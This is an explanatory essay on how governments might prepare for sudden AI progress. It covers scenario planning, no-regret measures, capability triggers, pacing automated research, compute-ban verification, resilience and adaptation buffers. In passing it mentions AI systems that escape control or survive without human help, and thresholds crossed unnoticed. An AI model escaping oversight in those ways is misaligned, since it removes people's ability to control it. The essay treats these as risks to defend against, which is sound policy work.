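In the RAND essay *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, first published in Foreign Affairs in 2025, Matan Chorev and Joel Predd argue that national security leaders should be ready for AI events that could force decisions on them this decade, whether or not those leaders expect rapid progress. They cite events that disrupted three presidents' foreign policy plans. The attacks of September 11, 2001 ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce US commitments abroad. Revolutions in the Arab world drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset Joe Biden's hope for a stable relationship with Moscow. Officials could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for their hardest consequences.

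Governments can plan for the worst without predicting that it will happen. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, Chorev himself rejects the idea that everything we know about the world "goes away overnight", although he expects some significant breaks with the past.

AI has several worst cases, and preparing for one can make another more likely. Mitre gives two examples in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). A crash programme like the Manhattan Project makes sense for a government that fears losing its lead, but it might spur China to race. A moratorium would reduce the danger of losing control of an AI system, but it might let China get ahead and weaponise the technology. Telling a president to assume the worst therefore doesn't tell them which to choose. The instruction is more useful for testing existing plans,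 because officials can ask how each plan would perform if their main assumption were wrong.

### Planning for several futures

Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the government, make this sort of test systematic. In their Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reprinted by Kritik Bakış (2026), Sullivan and Feldman (2026) argue that every confident AI strategy rests on hidden assumptions. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

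| Superintelligence? | Copying | China racing? | What the United States might emphasise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hard | Yes | Possible Manhattan-style mobilisation, very strict export controls |
| Yes | Hard | No | Managing its lead, with development slow enough for safety to keep up |
| Yes | Easy | Yes | Resilience, while staying at the frontier for defence |
| Yes | Easy | No | Using a short lead to strengthen defences |
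| No | Hard | Yes | Long-term research and wide adoption |
| No | Hard | No | Safety and broadly shared gains |
| No | Easy | Yes | Spreading US systems abroad quickly |
| No | Easy | No | Making trusted systems the default, many of them open |

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely and check whether each policy makes sense there. Officials should then look for ways to limit the damage in the worst worlds, even if those seem unlikely, and favour policies that are reversible or work in several worlds. The government should keep a plan ready for each world, while intelligence agencies watch for signs such as faster copying or a change in Chinese investment.

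The method is good for finding out why people disagree. Strict controls on chip exports, for example, are valuable if US advances are hard to copy, but much less so if China can reproduce them anyway. Two officials who disagree about the controls may do so because they disagree about how hard copying is.

The method can mislead someone who counts worlds without weighing them by probability. A policy that works in five of the eight worlds is not robust if the other three have a combined probability of 90 percent. The method also relies on seeing the signs in time, and some of the most important ones are inside companies. Keeping eight plans current is a lot of work, so a small staff might do better with two or three good ones.

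### Measures worth having either way

Governments need the least evidence to justify inexpensive measures. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) propose that a strategy start with no-regret steps, which are worth taking whether AI progress turns out fast or slow. They think AI may take longer to affect geopolitics than some enthusiasts claim, so a step that helps only after a jump in capability would not qualify.

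The America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* makes several requests that are good candidates: real-time knowledge of AI's security-related abilities, more AI experts in government, and agencies with clear responsibility for testing frontier models. These would help even a government that only wants to buy good software.

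For example, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year and a staff of 184 for CAISI, the federal centre that tests frontier models. Delaying the larger budget by a year saves the full $84 million. If having it a year earlier would avoid 1 percent of a $1 trillion loss, or $10 billion, the spending is worthwhile when the yearly chance of such a loss is above 0.84 percent, even with no other benefit.

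No-regret measures work only if they bring real benefits even when AI progresses slowly, and it is easy to apply the label too broadly. IFP includes tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment among the measures that it says meet its low-cost test. Those controls reduce companies' sales and can anger China, so someone who expects slow progress might regret them. Small, popular steps can also give a false sense of security. For example, a government can learn from better testing that a dangerous model exists, but testing doesn't repair hospital computers.

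### Keeping options open

In *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage* (2026), RAND researcher Matt Chessen proposes a strategy based on uncertainty, called Freedom of Action. He compares seven broad strategies, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and argues that each depends on unsettled assumptions and tends to fail in its own way. Because committing too early or too late closes off options, he wants the United States to build up its ability to choose later.

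Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises the details. The best choice depends on five unknowns:

- how close AI is to being too dangerous to continue
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist
- whether countries can cooperate on restraint
- whether one country can gain a decisive lead
- whether governments can suppress AI programmes by force or technology controls

In the meantime, the strategy calls for spending on AI safety, tools to monitor AI at home and abroad, reform of the security agencies, and crisis plans. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that the United States needs to spend a lot of money, and that its current approach is closer to simply accelerating AI.

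This strategy works only if the options stay open while the government waits, and some of them conflict. Rapid AI development keeps open the option of dominance, but it may close the option of a moratorium by spreading chips and better algorithms. Leaders can also always say that more information is coming, and may put off a decision until only one choice remains. As a safeguard, the government could write down what event would close each option and how much time it would need to act before that event.

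### Triggers that people can miss or ignore

A government can deal with indecision by adopting a trigger policy, in which it names a capability or event and agrees in advance what will happen when someone observes it. Most of the argument then takes place before the crisis, and most of the burden comes only if the trigger is reached. IFP wants CAISI to draw up guidelines of this kind, with risk thresholds and a response for each, but it doesn't ask companies or the government to commit to them yet.

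The trigger for government action has to be well below the dangerous level, because capability keeps rising while officials respond. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a person 500 hours, and the length of the tasks it can do doubles every four months. If the response takes a year, task length will double three times in that period, so the trigger should be at about 63 hours (500 divided by 8). If progress sped up so that task length doubled every two months, it would double six times during the response. The trigger would then have to be at about eight hours, and one set at 63 hours would come about six months too late.

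A lower threshold for action produces more false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a dangerous jump this year. A test detects 90 percent of such jumps but also gives a false alarm in 10 percent of years without a jump. The chance of a correct alarm is 4.5 percent and the chance of a false one is 9.5 percent, so about two in three alarms would be false. An expensive response to each would soon lose political support. It makes more sense to respond to the first alarm with cheap measures, such as extra testing and daily contact with the company, and save expensive ones for stronger evidence.

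A model can also pass a threshold without anyone outside the company noticing, as may have happened with Anthropic's early warning threshold. Governments may ignore even a trigger that everyone sees. Leading AI companies have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if competitors do, and a government under pressure from a rival state could do the same. Writing the response into law makes the trigger harder to ignore, but it also means that a false alarm would set off the response. Independent testers and a short, public process for cancelling a response would reduce both problems but not eliminate them.

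### Building the means to pace automated research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP identifies three claims behind the letter: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would create serious risks, and the ability to pace it is a good response.

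IFP found some empirical support for the first claim but considers it uncertain. It thinks the other two rest more on qualitative arguments, and notes that the letter gives no specific justification for any of them. The signatures are still some evidence, because many of the signatories presumably see what unreleased models can do. But the letter is worded broadly enough that people who favor very different policies could sign it.

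IFP's own version of pacing is a trigger policy. Officials would work out which kinds of automated research are likely to create severe risks and set a threshold for each. Above the threshold, the government would encourage companies to move computing power and staff to other work, such as bringing existing AI to more users, making models safer, or helping society withstand attacks and accidents. AI might still improve much faster than it does today, but the policy would aim to prevent leaps in hacking ability like the one from Claude Mythos from happening every week or every day.

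Pacing can work only if someone can tell dangerous research from the rest, which will sometimes be hard. Teaching a model to follow long instructions more reliably could count as safety work, but it would also make the model a better AI researcher. A company could continue dangerous research by calling it safety work, and an inspector might be unsure whether it had broken the rules.

Governments also need a way to check on rivals. IFP thinks the United States might be able to enforce limits at home with ordinary legal threats, but this could put its companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. An international agreement would need technology that lets each country verify what the other's chips are doing. IFP therefore recommends hardware test sites, prizes, government research programmes, and a fully verifiable data centre. If AI research is fully automated by 2028, as leaders at OpenAI and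 Anthropic have estimated, these tools may not be ready in time. IFP also calls for both tighter chip controls to extend the US lead and joint risk guidelines with China, but the controls may lead Chinese leaders to refuse the guidelines.

### Keeping the ability to restrain AI

Governments that wait may lose the ability to slow AI down. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how this could happen. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has also written about how to halt dangerous AI work, so he is more favourable to restraint than most. Here he makes the milder recommendation that governments preserve the option of restraint, and says that his proposals don't amount to a halt.

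His model of restraint is a ban on training runs above a certain amount of computing power. Governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new ones, limit research that undermines the ban, and let other countries check that they comply. People could keep using existing models. He concentrates on training because it is much easier to control than the use of models. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few.

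Barnett lists 15 developments that would weaken such a system and considers five almost impossible to reverse. One is better training methods, which by his estimates cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need only 100 after a little over six years at the slow end of that range, or after about 20 months at the fast end. The other four are new approaches to AI that get around the threshold, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of AI systems that can survive without human help. Creating a dangerous model is hard to undo even if it stays secret, because the weights of the top open models fit into about one terabyte and no government has a way to prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

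Some obstacles are easier to reverse. The political influence of AI companies can decline, and governments can change their minds about inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on nuclear sites despite deep mistrust.

Barnett considers several measures cheap today, including tracking where chips are, adding tamper-resistant location devices to new ones, keeping chip production among a few producers, requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents, and exchanging information with China. These measures could fail if enough chips are already hidden, if training methods improve too fast, or if a major power refuses inspection. They also have drawbacks that he plays down. For example, he suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and steering them to cloud services, which would make universities and small firms more dependent on a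 few large companies.

Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. Irreversibility is a strong reason to take some precautions before the evidence is complete. But it doesn't settle when to act on its own, because the same argument would have applied equally well five years ago and would still apply five years from now. A government therefore has to judge each measure by its cost and by how quickly the option it would preserve is disappearing.

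### Resilience and adaptation buffers

Governments can make society more resilient without knowing when AGI will arrive. Resilience means limiting the damage from an attack or accident and recovering quickly, whatever the cause, for example by making power stations easier to restart. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) recommends resilience as the central goal of AI policy and criticises the current wait-and-see approach for failing to strengthen society.

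Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds an economic argument. He expects damaging AI accidents to become normal, because companies are connecting unpredictable AI agents to already complex systems. In a Deloitte survey he cites, only one in five firms using AI had a mature way to govern autonomous agents. A country that adopts AI later but suffers less damage could therefore end up ahead.

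Suppose country A gains $100 billion a year from AI but loses 40 percent of it to accidents and misuse, leaving $60 billion. Country B starts two years later but loses only 10 percent, leaving $90 billion. After six years each has gained a total of $360 billion, and from then on B is ahead. B's resilience would have made up for its later start even though no jump in AI capability occurred.

Resilience works only if society survives the initial damage and can repair it. It offers little protection against a catastrophe that kills most people, or against a superintelligent system that keeps adapting to the defences. Those who would have to pay for resilience also often don't receive most of the benefit. A water company that buys backup equipment also protects the homes and businesses that depend on it, so it will tend to spend too little unless the government pays or sets rules.

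In a 2025 essay, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed that governments use "adaptation buffers" to strengthen defences. These are the periods between the first appearance of a capability at the frontier and its spread to almost everyone. Because the cost of matching a given model keeps falling, she thinks governments cannot keep a dangerous capability scarce for ever.

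The main difficulty is that the buffer may be too short. If it lasts only as long as open-weight models trail the frontier, about four months, a hospital group that needs 18 months to repair its systems would be less than a quarter of the way through when attackers got the same tools. Defenders also have to learn of the capability when the buffer starts, not when a company announces it. The buffer gives no protection from the first developer, from anyone who steals the model, or from an AI system that escapes control before it is released. It works best for dangers that can be fixed fairly quickly, such as flaws in software that its makers can update remotely, and badly for equipment that technicians have to replace by hand.

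### The costs of acting early

The most practical objection to early action is that it may tie rules to technology that soon becomes outdated. A law that applies only above a certain amount of training computation may miss a smaller model that becomes just as capable through better methods or by spending longer on each answer. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by letting an expert agency adjust the threshold and by making the law expire unless they renew it, although it could then lapse just before it is needed. Measures such as training staff or building secure test centres are less likely to become outdated than detailed rules about models.

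Slowing AI development could also lead to deaths. IFP stresses that advanced AI might bring new medicines and faster economic growth. Suppose a one-year slowdown postpones treatments that would save 100,000 people a year. To prevent as many deaths as it causes, the slowdown would have to lower the chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people by 0.1 percentage points. Someone who expects a larger reduction should favour the slowdown, but not someone who expects it to move research to less careful developers. This is a strong objection to a broad halt but a weak one to most preparation, which doesn't delay any medicine.

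Governments could also misuse the powers they acquire for an emergency. A system that can locate every AI chip and stop unapproved training could also help a government silence opponents or protect favoured companies. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience partly because strict limits on who may build AI would concentrate it in a few hands and create single points of failure. IFP shares some of this concern, and one of its tests for early measures is that they should not create a regulatory body likely to be misused. Courts, public reporting and narrow legal definitions can limit abuse, although a government that believes it faces a catastrophe may try to set them aside.

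Supporters of preparation reply that waiting could lead to worse laws. After a major accident, frightened voters may demand immediate action, and politicians may adopt whatever proposal is available. IFP cites a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also block useful work on other problems. Legislators who had already debated narrower powers, with safeguards, would have a better alternative to pass.

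Preparing for a jump can also alarm rival states, although Frelinger points out in RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026) that some fears about AGI are self-induced. Visibly defensive preparations, such as backup power for hospitals, are less likely to alarm them than a secret national AI project.

Governments must also divide their attention between future dangers and present ones. Bengio and colleagues report that people already use AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images made without the subject's consent, and that data on how often this happens remain limited. A system for reporting incidents could help with both present and future dangers if it covered fraud as well as escaped models, and better cyber security also protects people from today's criminals. But investigators who are preparing for superintelligence have less time for fraud cases. A government could protect the staff and budgets for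 present harms before it moves money to more speculative ones, though it would then prepare for a jump more slowly.
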